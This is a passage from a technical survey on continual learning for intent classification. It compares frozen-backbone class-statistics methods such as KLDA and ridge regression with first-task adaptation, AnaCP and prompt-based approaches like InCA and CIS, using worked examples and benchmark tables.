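Freezing the backbone removes the first cause, changes to shared weights. Stored statistics remove the second, the missing comparison between old and new classes. KLDA never sees a January message together with a February intent, but the boundary between two classes depends only on their means and the shared covariance, so the bank can calculate it months after deleting the texts. In LDA, with equally common classes, the boundary runs through the midpoint between the means, and its direction follows from $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_A-\mu_B)$. In Lanzillotta and colleagues' image experiments, a classical classifier did well when it had the true mean and spread of each class, which also suggests that this can work.

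An assumption about the shape of the classes replaces the missing comparison. If that assumption is wrong for some pair of intents, the boundary between them is in the wrong place, and the bank has no old texts left to check it against.

### Does one class per task make half the problem vanish?

Momeni and colleagues justify KLDA with Kim and colleagues' decomposition. They argue that each class is effectively its own task, so within-task prediction is always correct, and that each class's Gaussian detects texts that don't belong to that class. Momeni and Liu repeat the argument in their survey.

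The first part is true, but it only moves all the difficulty into task prediction, which becomes the original problem of choosing among 150 intents. Any classifier can be described this way, including a plainly fine-tuned one that has forgotten nearly everything, so the argument can't explain why KLDA does better.

Smaller tasks also require more accurate detectors. In the earlier example, where the right detector outputs 0.9 and each of the others 0.1, the right task got a probability of 0.50 with ten tasks. With 150 one-class tasks, it would get only 0.06. To raise that probability to 0.9, each wrong detector would have to output no more than about 0.0007.

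Calling the Gaussians detectors is also only partly accurate. KLDA's linear score leaves out $h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$, the term that lowers every class's likelihood when a text is unlike anything in training. Momeni and Liu's point that unusual inputs get a low likelihood therefore holds for the full Gaussian formula but not for KLDA's score. In the two-feature example, a message at (1, −20) is 42 standard deviations from *card lost* on the second feature, but it is even further from *failed top-up*, so the model assigns almost all the probability to *card lost*. To reject CLINC's 1,200 queries that fit no intent, the assistant would need the full distance and a threshold.

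What matters, then, is how well the Gaussian model fits.

### What the method assumes

The nearest-mean classifier assumes that every class spreads equally in all directions. McDonnell and colleagues found that this assumption fails for pretrained image features. LDA relaxes the assumption but still requires all classes to have the same covariance.

Quadratic discriminant analysis, which gives each class its own covariance, would avoid the error in the February example. Momeni and colleagues reject it because the storage grows with every class. The covariances would also be hard to estimate, because a 768-by-768 covariance has 295,296 distinct entries and CLINC has about 67 training texts per class in their setup.

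Sharing one covariance across classes seems to lower accuracy only slightly. In their later *AnaCP* experiments on images, Momeni and colleagues trained a classifier on synthetic features generated from each class's Gaussian. Using a separate covariance for each class instead of a shared one raised final accuracy by at most 0.7 points across five datasets and two backbones. This supports LDA's shared-covariance assumption only indirectly, because the experiments used the covariance to generate training data, not to compute LDA's boundaries.

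The classes need not be exactly Gaussian either. Bing and colleagues describe LDA as reasonably robust to departures from normality. In KLDA the classes can't be exactly Gaussian, because every new feature is a cosine and therefore bounded. McDonnell and colleagues argue that random projections into many dimensions make a Gaussian fit more suitable, which would help explain why the approximation works.

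The other assumption is that the frozen features already distinguish the classes. Momeni and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may suffer in a domain the backbone represents poorly, and suggest adapting the backbone on a large body of text from that domain before the first task. Momeni and Liu argue that continual learning does not require learning new features, because changing the existing ones without the old data disrupts what the system has already learned.

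### Ridge regression with two running sums

A frozen backbone also allows the bank to train a head exactly, as if it had kept every message. Ridge regression fits a linear head by least squares. Let $X$ contain the features of all texts, one row per text, and let $Y$ contain a 1 in the column of each text's class and 0 elsewhere. The head $W$ minimises

$$\lVert XW-Y\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2,$$

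where $\lambda$ penalises large weights. The solution is

$$W=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}H,\qquad G=X^\top X,\qquad H=X^\top Y .$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. $G$, the Gram matrix, sums the products of every pair of features over all texts, and each column of $H$ is the sum of the feature vectors of one class. Both are sums over texts, so the bank can update them each month and delete the messages:

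$$G_t=G_{t-1}+X_t^\top X_t,\qquad H_t=H_{t-1}+X_t^\top Y_t .$$

Each new intent adds a column to $H$ that starts at zero because no earlier text belongs to that intent. Texts can arrive in any order, including further examples of old intents.

Lesort and colleagues' points show the effect. The first task has A at (−1, 1) and B at (1, 1), and the second has C at (0, −2) and D at (−3, −2). The Gram matrix grows from the first task to the second:

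$$G_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad G_2=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}9&6\\6&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}11&6\\6&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

With $\lambda=0$, the final head gives these scores.

| Point | Row A | Row B | Row C | Row D | Best of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.01 | −0.46 | 0.19 | A |
| B | 0.01 | 0.12 | −0.14 | −0.30 | B |
| C | −0.46 | −0.14 | 0.59 | 0.11 | C |
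| D | 0.19 | −0.30 | 0.11 | 0.84 | D |

The Gram matrix of the old texts' features, $G_{\text{old}}$, is enough to compute a new classifier row's error on those texts without storing them. For a new row $w$, the squared error on all old texts, whose target is 0, is exactly $w^\top G_{\text{old}}\,w$, because the features never change and the loss is quadratic. Including this term in the loss penalises any new row that scores far from zero on old texts. The weight penalty in EWC has a similar quadratic form, but it is an approximation and has no values for rows that did not exist when it was computed.

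Stored class statistics can reveal information about individual texts when classes are small. Each class in this example has one text, so its column of $H$ is that text's feature vector. A bank with intents that each contain very few messages would be storing something close to the individual messages.

RanPAC, by McDonnell and colleagues, combines ridge regression with random features. It multiplies the backbone's features by a fixed random matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and computes the two sums on the result, which usually has 10,000 entries per image. The extra entries did not help without the nonlinear function, because a linear head on linear combinations of the features is still a linear function of the original features.

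RanPAC also sets $\lambda$ without old data. For each task, it computes the sums with 80% of the new data, tries 17 powers of ten for $\lambda$, and keeps the one with the lowest error on the other 20%. McDonnell and colleagues acknowledge that a value chosen on the current task alone may not be the best for all the data.

### How ridge regression relates to discriminant analysis

Both methods multiply class statistics by the inverse of a matrix that describes how features vary together. LDA's matrix measures variation around each class mean, while the Gram matrix measures it around zero and so combines variation within and between classes.

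*Cross-validation in high-dimensional spaces* (2018) proves that, with two classes, ridge regression and LDA with the same kind of regularisation are the same problem. With more than two classes, Bing and colleagues prove that the rows of LDA's weight matrix equal the regression's rows multiplied by an invertible matrix, if the features average zero and there is no penalty on the weights. The regression therefore contains the information needed for LDA, but the two methods can still predict different classes.

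McDonnell and colleagues write that LDA and their method are the same if all classes are equally common and the two matrices are equal, which they say happens when every feature averages zero. But equally common classes and zero-average features are not enough. Suppose one feature separates three equally common intents with means −1, 0 and 1. The ridge rows are proportional to the means, so the middle intent always scores 0. A message above zero scores higher for the right-hand intent, and one below zero scores higher for the left-hand intent, so the middle intent is never chosen. With a variance of 0.1 in each class, LDA gives a message at 0.2 scores of −7, 0 and −3, so it correctly chooses the middle intent.

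The difference comes from the constant $b_c$, which lowers LDA's scores for classes whose means are far from the origin. McDonnell and colleagues treat omitting it as a simplification. The omission probably matters less with hundreds of features, where class means rarely lie on a line, and random features help by adding dimensions.

The bank could postpone the choice between the two methods, because the Gram matrix, $H$ and the number of texts per intent are enough to compute both classifiers. Each class mean $\mu_c$ is a column of $H$ divided by its count $n_c$. Subtracting $\sum_c n_c\,\mu_c\mu_c^\top$ from the Gram matrix and dividing by $N$ gives LDA's shared covariance exactly. With these sums, KLDA also no longer needs to receive each class all at once.

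Momeni and colleagues left ridge regression out of their comparison on text, but *AnaCP* tested all these approaches on images. The table gives last accuracy with the same DINO-v2 backbone. GACL is based on ridge regression.

| Last accuracy (%) | CIFAR100 | ImageNet-R | CUB | TinyImageNet | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest class mean | 86.20 | 75.11 | 86.87 | 83.17 | 55.36 |
| LDA | 87.57 | 77.25 | 89.51 | 82.69 | 87.20 |
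| KLDA | 88.64 | 77.75 | 89.54 | 82.91 | 86.40 |
| GACL | 90.10 | 81.74 | 89.37 | 86.70 | 84.52 |

The shared covariance helped most on Cars, where it added 32 points, so a frozen model can distinguish classes that look alike. L2P's learned prompts did very badly on the same dataset. On TinyImageNet, LDA, which uses the shared covariance, did slightly worse than the class means alone.

KLDA's kernel added at most about one point over LDA and lowered the score by 0.8 points on Cars. With MoCo-v3, a weaker backbone, KLDA scored below LDA on three of the five datasets. On text, KLDA beat LDA on all four benchmarks, by 0.7 to 3.1 points, so the kernel may suit language features better. Ridge regression clearly beat KLDA on three image datasets but scored about two points lower on Cars.

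## What is lost by never adapting the model to the new classes?

Stored means and covariances describe the features that the backbone produced when the bank computed them, so the backbone has to stay fixed. In the two-feature example, *card lost* has its mean at (1, 1) and *failed top-up* at (5, 3), with a variance of 16 for the first feature and 0.25 for the second. Suppose February's training raised the second feature of every message by 2. A typical lost-card message would then be at (1, 3). Its squared Mahalanobis distance would be 16 from the stored mean of *card lost* but only 1 from that of *failed top-up*. The bank could not recompute the means because it has deleted the messages.

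A fixed backbone's features never get better at the bank's task. Researchers disagree about how much is lost as a result.

### The case for leaving the features alone

Momeni and Liu argue that a good foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data, rarely needs new features during continual learning. One reason is that changing features harms performance on old classes. They also compare the model to an adult learning to recognise a new breed of dog, who already knows fur textures, ear shapes and body proportions and mainly has to attach a new name to them. The exception is specialised domains, where they would first adapt the model to unlabelled data from the field.

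Their main evidence is that KLDA's ensemble on frozen features roughly matches joint fine-tuning on the four text benchmarks. The match is less close on images. With the larger of two DINOv2 backbones, the ensemble scored 88.81% on CIFAR100 against 90.30% for joint fine-tuning, and 83.18% against 86.43% on TinyImageNet. Momeni and Liu suggest that image models may not yet have features as robust as those of language models. The text benchmarks are a fairly easy test of frozen features, because they mostly contain everyday requests and encyclopedia topics, which pretraining covers well.

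### Backbones that keep more and gain less

Kim and colleagues, who ran the head-retraining test, also measured how much a model gains from each new task:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\left(a_{i,i}-a_{i-1,i}\right).$$

The scores come from the measure that groups texts by their features without using labels, so the gain and backward transfer both describe the backbone rather than the head.

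Kim and colleagues then computed the correlation between the two across datasets and training methods for each of ten backbones. They used five grouping algorithms and three ways of scoring the groups, which gave 150 correlations. All were negative, ranging from −0.93 to −0.43 with a mean of −0.74. When a backbone gained more from new tasks, it usually lost more on old ones. They conclude that much of the progress in final accuracy comes from keeping the backbone close to its earlier state, which limits what it learns.

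### Part of the correlation is built in

The score just after learning, $a_{i,i}$, appears in both formulas with opposite signs. If it is three points higher by chance, the gain rises by three points and backward transfer falls by three, even though the model itself has not changed.

Suppose the scores before learning, just after learning and at the end of the sequence are independent random numbers with the same variance $v$. The gain and backward transfer then each have variance $2v$, and their covariance is $-v$, so this effect alone gives a correlation of −0.5. Many of the correlations for the encoder models, such as BERT, are close to this value, between −0.5 and −0.7. Those for the generative models, from −0.70 to −0.93, are harder to explain this way.

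Kim and colleagues acknowledge the overlap but reply that the formulas share the same term when the scores come from the trained head or a probe, and the correlations there are weak (−0.13 and −0.19 on average) and vary in sign. This is only a partial answer, because the strength of the built-in effect depends on how much the shared score varies. In their additional runs with full fine-tuning, the gain at the trained head stayed between 84 and 96 points, while backward transfer ranged from −55 to −94. Nearly all the variation in backward transfer came from the final score, so the shared term had little influence.

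The sum of the two quantities for a task is the net change in score from before learning to the end of the sequence, because the score they share cancels. Kim and colleagues report that this sum rises with model size within the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, mostly because larger models forget less. The gain hardly changes with size.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning on Banking

Kim and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with Llama-3.2-1B on Banking, comparing LoRA, which trains only a small correction to the weights, with plain fine-tuning of all weights. The first row of the table shows the comparison they highlight, and the other two rows come from the same runs.

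| Banking, Llama-3.2-1B (points) | Backward transfer, LoRA | Backward transfer, all weights | Gain, LoRA | Gain, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping without labels | −1.91 | −3.71 | 2.70 | 6.06 |
| Nearest class mean | −3.94 | −2.27 | 6.29 | 6.67 |
| Ten nearest neighbours | −2.95 | −1.82 | 2.65 | 4.32 |

By the grouping measure, LoRA forgot about half as much as full fine-tuning and gained less than half as much. By the other two measures, it also gained less but forgot more. On CLINC, LoRA forgot more even by the grouping measure, losing 8.90 points against 5.63 for full fine-tuning, with almost the same gain. The evidence that LoRA forgets less because it learns less is therefore weak.

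The trade-off also varies by method. CLSER, which rehearses stored real texts, gained 16.89 points on Banking and lost only 1.02 by the grouping measure. By nearest class mean it gained 19.24 and lost 9.39, still a better net result than either method in the table.

### SEQ\*: train the backbone once

The bank does not have to choose between changing the backbone every month and never changing it. It could adapt the backbone to January's messages, freeze it, and only then start collecting statistics or training rows for the head. SEQ\*, the method that Zheng and colleagues built on their probing results, works this way:

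1. In January, fine-tune the whole model briefly, for one pass over the data with BERT or three with a generative model. Then freeze the backbone for good.
2. At the end of each month, freeze the head's rows for that month's intents. Later months train only their own rows.
3. Score each intent by the cosine of the angle between its row and the message's features, so that a longer row gives no advantage.
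4. As an option, create the rows for all future intents in January and include them in the softmax from the start.

The fourth step partly makes up for the missing comparison between old and new classes. January's training lowers the future classes' scores on January's messages, which February's training cannot do because those messages are gone by then. The step requires knowing how many classes will arrive, which a benchmark fixes in advance but the bank would have to guess.

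The table shows final accuracy with Pythia-410M and no stored examples. The second row gives the best score on each dataset among six earlier methods, including LAMOL, L2KD and PCLL. Topic3 is the mixture of three topic datasets.

| Final accuracy (%) | CLINC | Banking | FewRel | TACRED | Topic3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning, cosine scores | 5.97 | 11.10 | 11.40 | 10.08 | 16.89 |
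| Best earlier method | 47.09 | 57.00 | 37.08 | 32.70 | 74.45 |
| Backbone frozen from the start, old rows frozen | 62.72 | 44.09 | 33.58 | 28.02 | 53.18 |
| Same, after adapting to the first task | 75.96 | 53.76 | 46.12 | 36.55 | 50.77 |
| Same, with rows for future classes | 84.51 | 67.12 | 61.99 | 44.34 | 70.56 |

In 2023, the full method, SEQ\*, beat the earlier ones on four of the five datasets. Without the rows for future classes, it beat them on only three. Replacing cosine scores with ordinary scores in the fourth row's version cut accuracy on CLINC from 75.96% to 19.06%. SEQ\* took 24 minutes on CLINC, compared with 68 to 199 minutes for the methods that rehearse synthetic texts. Classifiers based on class statistics have since surpassed its accuracy. With Llama-3.2-1B on CLINC, Kim and colleagues list 83.72% for SEQ\* and 96.71% for KLDA's ensemble.

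The third and fourth rows differ only in the first step, so comparing them shows how adapting the model once affects results on text. It raised them by 8 to 13 points on four datasets and lowered them by about two on Topic3, whose data Zheng and colleagues consider closer to the pretraining data.

Better accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the backbone has learned new distinctions. On CLINC, a linear probe scored 91.05% on the original features and 91.12% on those of SEQ\*. The extra 13 points of accuracy on CLINC probably came from features that suit a head trained one task at a time.

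On FewRel, adapting the backbone to the first ten of the 80 relations improved its features, raising the probe score from 52.18% to 77.47%. Fine-tuning through all eight tasks achieved about the same score, and the best LAMOL backbone scored four points higher. Most of the improvement from these methods was therefore available after a single task.

SEQ\* did less well on Few-NERD, a dataset in which the model labels words with fine-grained types such as "Airport" and "Hotel". Its macro-F1, which weights all types equally, was 28.21, against 34.65 for the best method that kept training. Zheng and colleagues suggest that some of these types may not have appeared in BERT's pretraining data. On two other entity datasets with fewer types, SEQ\* scored highest, by about 9 and 23 points.

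### First-session adaptation and RanPAC

*First Session Adaptation* (Panos, Kobe and colleagues, 2023) uses the same compromise with a head based on linear discriminant analysis. It trains a temporary linear head together with the backbone on the first task, then discards the head and freezes the backbone. From then on, the method computes the class means and a covariance matrix from running sums. Adding the identity matrix to the covariance makes it invertible from the first task, which KLDA's published formulas do not guarantee.

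Panos and colleagues adapt all the backbone's weights when there are many training examples. When there are few, they train only a scale and a shift for the outputs of its layers, a technique called FiLM. On images, this significantly beat the previous best methods in 15 of 16 settings. They reason that the first adaptation matters most, because the ideal features change little between later tasks. That is plausible for a bank whose January messages already show how its customers write, but less certain if January covers only cards and a later month brings a business with its own jargon. They also propose a measure, computed from unlabelled inputs, that predicts how much adaptation will help.

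McDonnell and colleagues added the same step to RanPAC, which combines random features with ridge regression, and found the random features particularly useful after adaptation. On seven image datasets, RanPAC cut the final error rate by 20% to 62% compared with earlier methods using the same backbone.

The benefit of adapting the model depends heavily on the backbone. *AnaCP* (Momeni et al.) compares a plain nearest-class-mean classifier with APER, which adapts the model on the first task, in image experiments. On ImageNet-R, adaptation raised accuracy from 75.11% to 80.61% with DINO-v2 and from 37.75% to 54.79% with the weaker MoCo-v3. On CUB, it made no difference with DINO-v2 but added 17.5 points with MoCo-v3.

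Adapting the model once is still common. *Advancing Analytic Class-Incremental Learning through Vision-Language Calibration* (2026) compares methods that all adapt the model only on the first task, because their exact solutions need a fixed input distribution. *Partition-Invariant Federated Class-Incremental Learning via Closed-Form Aggregation of Sufficient Statistics* (2026) allows one adaptation stage for data that differ from the backbone's pretraining data.

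### How AnaCP keeps adapting without gradient descent

AnaCP starts with a backbone adapted to the first task, then adjusts the features again with every task, using formulas instead of training. As in RanPAC, a fixed random matrix and a nonlinear function expand the backbone's features $x$ into 5,000 random features $z$. Ridge regression then maps $z$ back to a vector of the same length as $x$. In RanPAC, the regression target is a 1 in the column of the correct class, while in AnaCP it is a vector $p_c$ chosen for each class $c$. All messages about lost cards should therefore end up near the same point.

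The solution has the familiar form

$$W=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}H,\qquad H=\sum_c n_c\,m_c\,p_c^\top ,$$

where $G$ is the Gram matrix of the random features, $m_c$ is the mean of $z$ for class $c$, and $n_c$ is the number of texts in the class. The targets appear only as $p_c$, separately from the means and counts. In March, the bank could choose new targets for January's intents and recompute $W$ exactly as if it still had January's messages.

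The targets start as the class means of $x$. Two intents with similar means would stay hard to distinguish, so AnaCP pushes the means apart. It first rescales the features so that they vary equally in every direction, for the same reason that LDA divides by the variance. It then moves each mean one unit, forwards or backwards, along its own direction, which is at right angles to those of the other classes, and reverses the rescaling.

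Suppose the rescaled means of *card lost* and *link to existing card* are (3, 1) and (3, −1), so the cosine of the angle between them is 0.80. Their directions are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Adding each direction to its mean gives (3.71, 1.71) and (3.71, −1.71), and the cosine falls to 0.65.

The published rule for choosing whether to step forwards or backwards lacks a −1 that appears in its proof. In this example, the rule as printed would move both means backwards and raise the cosine to 0.97, so an implementation should follow the proof. The proof guarantees an improvement only if the step is small enough. Momeni and colleagues set the step to 1 after tuning on part of CIFAR100's training data.

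Because $W$ changes with each task, the adapted features of old classes change too, and running sums over them would become outdated. AnaCP therefore fits a new ridge classifier on synthetic features as its final classifier. For each class, it draws 100 vectors from a Gaussian with the stored mean and the shared covariance, then passes them through the current projection. This is pseudo-replay without a text generator, which could forget or produce wrong labels.

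AnaCP can only rearrange the information in the frozen features. If the backbone gives two kinds of message identical features, no later projection can separate them.

### The evidence comes from images

Momeni and colleagues tested AnaCP on the same five image datasets as the prompt methods.

| Last accuracy (%) | CIFAR100 | ImageNet-R | CUB | TinyImageNet | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-v2: best earlier method | 90.10 | 84.78 | 89.54 | 86.70 | 87.48 |
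| DINO-v2: AnaCP | 92.15 | 86.60 | 90.57 | 87.35 | 90.65 |
| DINO-v2: joint fine-tuning | 93.35 | 88.79 | 89.87 | 88.81 | 89.92 |
| MoCo-v3: linear classifier, all classes at once | 83.81 | 59.16 | 63.19 | 81.12 | 41.95 |
| MoCo-v3: best earlier method | 82.10 | 62.50 | 72.69 | 78.78 | 72.61 |
| MoCo-v3: AnaCP | 83.70 | 67.30 | 78.61 | 79.32 | 78.70 |
| MoCo-v3: joint fine-tuning | 87.45 | 73.54 | 79.24 | 82.54 | 81.98 |

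The AnaCP paper reports a gain of 1.03 to 3.17 points over the best earlier method with DINO-v2, although its own figures show a gain of only 0.65 points on TinyImageNet. AnaCP also beat joint fine-tuning on CUB and Cars.

The share of the gain that comes from repeated adaptation varies by dataset. Removing the projection while keeping the adapted backbone, the random features and the ridge classifier lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.5 points. That drop is less than half of the gain on Cars, about half on CIFAR100, most of it on ImageNet-R and CUB, and all of it on TinyImageNet. With a strong backbone, adapting the features after the first task evidently adds about a point of accuracy.

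There was more to gain from adaptation with MoCo-v3. On ImageNet-R, AnaCP reached 67.30%, about 8 points above a linear classifier trained on the original features of all classes at once and 6 points below joint fine-tuning. The experiments do not show how much of the 8 points came from adapting to the first task and how much from the later projections. On Cars, the linear classifier is a poor baseline, because LDA reached 69.72% on the same frozen features.

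Training AnaCP on CIFAR100 took about nine minutes, while joint fine-tuning took almost two hours. The projection and final classifier took five seconds of the nine minutes. For 200 classes, AnaCP stores about 107 million numbers, roughly three quarters as many as BART-base has weights.

### What this suggests for specialised text

Momeni and colleagues did not test AnaCP on text. If language models behave like the image models, a bank sorting ordinary customer requests would gain about a point from repeated adaptation, and a hospital sorting notes full of rare abbreviations might gain much more. The comparison is loose because MoCo-v3 is weaker from having learned from fewer images, while the hospital would be using a strong language model in an unfamiliar field.

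The best direct evidence on text is the FewRel result, where a single adaptation raised the probe's accuracy by 25 points. Kim and colleagues report Pythia-410M figures that seem to contradict this result but are too doubtful to settle the question. They list 94.55% on FewRel for KLDA's ensemble, close to the 95.35% of joint training, which would mean that freezing the model loses almost no accuracy even there. A kernel classifier can beat a linear probe, but 42 points is a very large margin for the same frozen model. Their scores for this method on CLINC and Banking, 96.62% and 93.03%, are also identical to those that Momeni's group had published for a different backbone, BART-base, with different data splits.

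A bank or hospital could measure the benefit of adaptation on its own data while it still has the first month's messages. It would adapt a copy of the backbone to half of that month's intents, then build two class-statistics classifiers for the other half, one using the adapted copy and one using the original. The second half stands in for intents that arrive later, so if the adapted copy does clearly better, that would justify adapting the backbone before freezing it.

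## Can a large language model learn new classes without ordinary fine-tuning?

Class-statistics methods freeze the backbone but still compute a new classifier for its features. A large language model can classify messages without one. The bank lists every intent in the prompt, with a description or a few example messages for each, then adds the customer's message and asks the model for the matching intent. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's weights don't change, so the bank has to send the list again with every message.

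An in-context prompt is ordinary text, whereas a soft prompt consists of vectors learned in training. In March the bank adds a paragraph for each new intent and leaves January's paragraphs unchanged. The prompt then contains old and new intents together, so the model can compare them directly, which it can't do when it trains on one month at a time.

*Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) points out that tasks in one long prompt can still interfere with each other, even though no parameters change. In a translation experiment in *Nested Learning* (2025), a model given material on two unfamiliar languages, one after the other, translated far worse than when it was given material on only one. Its performance fell almost to its pretrained level.

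### How long the prompt gets

A short CLINC request with its label and some formatting takes roughly 20 tokens. Five examples for each of the 150 intents therefore take about 15,000 tokens, and the 10,000 training texts in Momeni and colleagues' version of the benchmark take about 200,000.

In their 2024 experiments, Momeni and colleagues list context windows (the longest input a model accepts) of 32,000 tokens for Mistral-7B, 128,000 for Llama 3 and 2 million for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Five examples per intent fit into all three, but the whole training set fits only into Gemini's. Even when the examples fit, the model has to process the full list for every message, unless the system can reuse its computations for the part of the prompt that doesn't change. With 1,000 customer messages a day, a 15,000-token prompt adds up to 15 million tokens a day.

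### InCA shortens the list first

InCA, the system in that 2024 paper, picks a few likely classes and describes only those in the prompt. It prepares each new class in three steps.

1. The language model turns every training text into tags, which are short phrases for its topic and for related topics.
2. A small sentence encoder turns each tag into a vector. The system stores the average tag vector of the class and updates a covariance matrix that all classes share, much as in discriminant analysis.
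3. The language model writes a summary of the class, at most 256 tokens long, from 20 randomly chosen training texts.

The averages and the covariance make up what Momeni and colleagues call the external continual learner. It involves no gradient descent, and the bank can delete the messages once it has the summary.

Suppose a customer writes "I found my lost card. Am I still able to use it?", a message labeled *link to existing card* in the Banking dataset. The language model might produce the tags "lost card", "found card" and "reactivate card". The external learner measures the Mahalanobis distance from each tag to each class, then averages the distances for each class.

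| Tag | *card lost* | *link to existing card* | *card arrival* | *failed top-up* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lost card | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| found card | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| reactivate card | 2.4 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Average | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4.0 |

On its own, the external learner would wrongly answer *card lost*. InCA instead gives the language model the customer's message and the three closest classes, with their summaries. The model can then pick the right intent if the summary of *link to existing card* mentions customers who have found a card and want to use it again. InCA would have left that intent out of the prompt if it had ranked fourth.

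Three summaries take fewer than 800 tokens, while summaries of all 150 CLINC intents could take up to 38,400. Momeni and colleagues chose the number of candidates using a small validation set, and it did not exceed three on any dataset.

### Results, and the case for simply using a longer prompt

Momeni and colleagues tested InCA on CLINC, Banking, DBpedia and HWU. They compared it with prompts that contain the summaries of all classes.

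| Final accuracy (%) | CLINC | Banking | DBpedia | HWU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, InCA | 94.40 | 84.90 | 84.20 | 86.61 |
| Mistral-7B, all summaries | 86.93 | 65.90 | 65.30 | 81.04 |
| Llama3-8B, InCA | 95.73 | 84.30 | 87.60 | 87.45 |
| Llama3-8B, all summaries | 83.73 | 77.80 | 72.70 | 83.27 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, InCA | 95.32 | 86.15 | 91.63 | 89.22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, all summaries | 93.86 | 83.52 | 79.64 | 87.27 |
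| Mistral-7B, joint fine-tuning | 97.60 | 92.50 | 95.70 | 90.43 |

With the same Mistral model, fine-tuning on one task after another reached only 51.27% accuracy on CLINC and 27.77% on Banking. InCA still scored 3 to 12 points below joint fine-tuning. With only 10 examples per class, however, InCA kept nearly all its accuracy and beat joint fine-tuning on the same examples.

The final accuracy is also a lower bound on how often the candidates include the right class, since the language model can choose only from the candidates. With Mistral, the candidates included the right class for at least 94.4% of CLINC texts, 84.9% for Banking, 84.2% for DBpedia and 86.6% for HWU. Momeni and colleagues plot the actual shares and describe the right class as almost always present. The external learner's first choice was much less accurate than the full system.

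Using all the summaries lowered accuracy in all 12 comparisons. Momeni and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant text in overlong prompts, but that is probably only part of the reason. InCA also uses more information about the classes, because its external learner draws on every training text while each summary draws on 20. For the long prompts, they also stored the open models' weights at 8-bit instead of 32-bit precision, which may have lowered accuracy somewhat.

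Gemini lost only 1.5 to 2.6 points on the three intent datasets when it read all the summaries, but 12 points on DBpedia. The Gemini model tested dates from 2024, and stronger current models would probably lose less. For a bank with 150 intents, the external learner may now help more by cutting costs than by reducing errors.

### Summaries that the model keeps rewriting

A bank may have access to a model only through a provider's interface, which returns text but not features or weights. *Continual Learning Using Only Large Language Model Prompting* (Qiu, Ke and Liu, 2025) proposes a method for this case called CIS (in-context continual learning via incremental summarization). The language model writes a summary of at most three sentences for each new class, and the bank stores only that summary. The method needs neither an encoder nor class statistics.

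CIS also handles new examples of old classes. If more lost-card messages arrive in March, the model uses January's summary and the new messages to write a replacement. The replacement can omit a detail from January's messages, so forgetting can still occur, but in the summary instead of the weights.

To classify a message, CIS splits the summaries into groups that fit into the prompt. For Banking with GPT-3.5, the groups contained 26, 26 and 25 intents. The model gives its confidence for every intent in each group, then compares the five intents with the highest confidence in a last prompt. A Banking message therefore takes four calls to the model.

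Qiu and colleagues used seven training texts per class, with two classes per task. They included only 80 of CLINC's intents to save money. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. CIS received three of the seven texts when a class first appeared and the other four at random times later.

| Final accuracy (%) | Banking (77 classes) | CLINC (80) | DBpedia (14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class names only, no examples | 50.22 | 80.67 | 93.36 |
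| CIS | 78.78 | 91.51 | 92.07 |
| All seven texts of every class in one prompt | 87.92 | 95.10 | 90.50 |
| Joint fine-tuning on the full training data | 91.19 | 97.92 | 99.00 |

Rewriting the summaries lowered accuracy only slightly. Llama scored 0.6 to 1.2 points higher on these datasets when it received all seven texts at once. But each summary was rewritten at most four times, and a bank that updates its summaries every month would soon rewrite them many more times.

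Compressing the texts into three sentences caused a larger drop in performance. On Banking, prompts with the summaries scored 9 points below a prompt with the original messages, probably because its intents often differ in details that a short summary leaves out. The choice of model mattered even more. CIS reached 66.47% on Banking with Mistral-7B and 85.20% with GPT-3.5.

For a bank, CIS satisfies the rule against storing old messages but creates another privacy problem, because an outside provider receives every message.

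### Reruns on newer, smaller models

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MIITA*, reran both methods on Banking with two Qwen3 models. Their own method, also called MIITA, stores directions for shifting the model's last hidden state to make correct answers more likely, and temporarily applies the relevant ones at test time. Each method could use storage equal to at most 1% of the training data.

| Banking, seven tasks | Qwen3-0.6B, final accuracy (%) | Backward transfer | Qwen3-4B, final accuracy (%) | Backward transfer |
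|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 65.31 | −11.44 | 68.42 | −9.85 |
| CIS | 66.78 | −10.60 | 71.84 | −8.88 |
| InCA | 71.20 | −8.72 | 76.48 | −6.95 |
| MIITA | 77.67 | −6.17 | 81.05 | −5.02 |

Both methods depend on the language model's ability to use text in its prompt, so lower scores with small models are plausible. But the budget makes the figures hard to interpret. Banking's training texts are less than a megabyte, so a 1% budget is under 10 kilobytes. The covariance matrix for InCA's usual encoder, which produces 384 numbers per tag, needs about 590 kilobytes at 4 bytes per number. The original InCA can't fit into such a budget, so its accuracy here depends on what the rerun removed.

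The accuracies in the LoRA row are also much higher than in earlier work. Kim and colleagues measured 14.90% for LoRA on Banking with Llama-3.2-1B, also over seven tasks, and Momeni and colleagues measured 27.77% with Mistral-7B. Unless the Qwen models resist forgetting far better than these models, the test must have been easier in some way.

### The sleep method moves recent knowledge into slower weights

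A prompt has no lasting effect on the model. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares prompt-based methods with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on sequences of tasks. It concludes that some kinds of change require new weights, while a system can handle others outside the model.

Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, do update the weights, but some more often than others. Their method builds on Hope, the architecture from *Nested Learning*. Hope replaces a fixed block of weights in each layer with a chain of blocks. The fast blocks change often and hold recent information, while the slow ones change rarely. If a fast block changes every 1,000 steps and the next one every 10,000, the fast block is overwritten ten times for each change to the slower one.

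The sleep phase saves the fast block's content before each of these changes:

1. The system computes the fast block's next update but does not apply it yet.
2. It adds a small set of new weights to the slower block, a low-rank correction like LoRA's.
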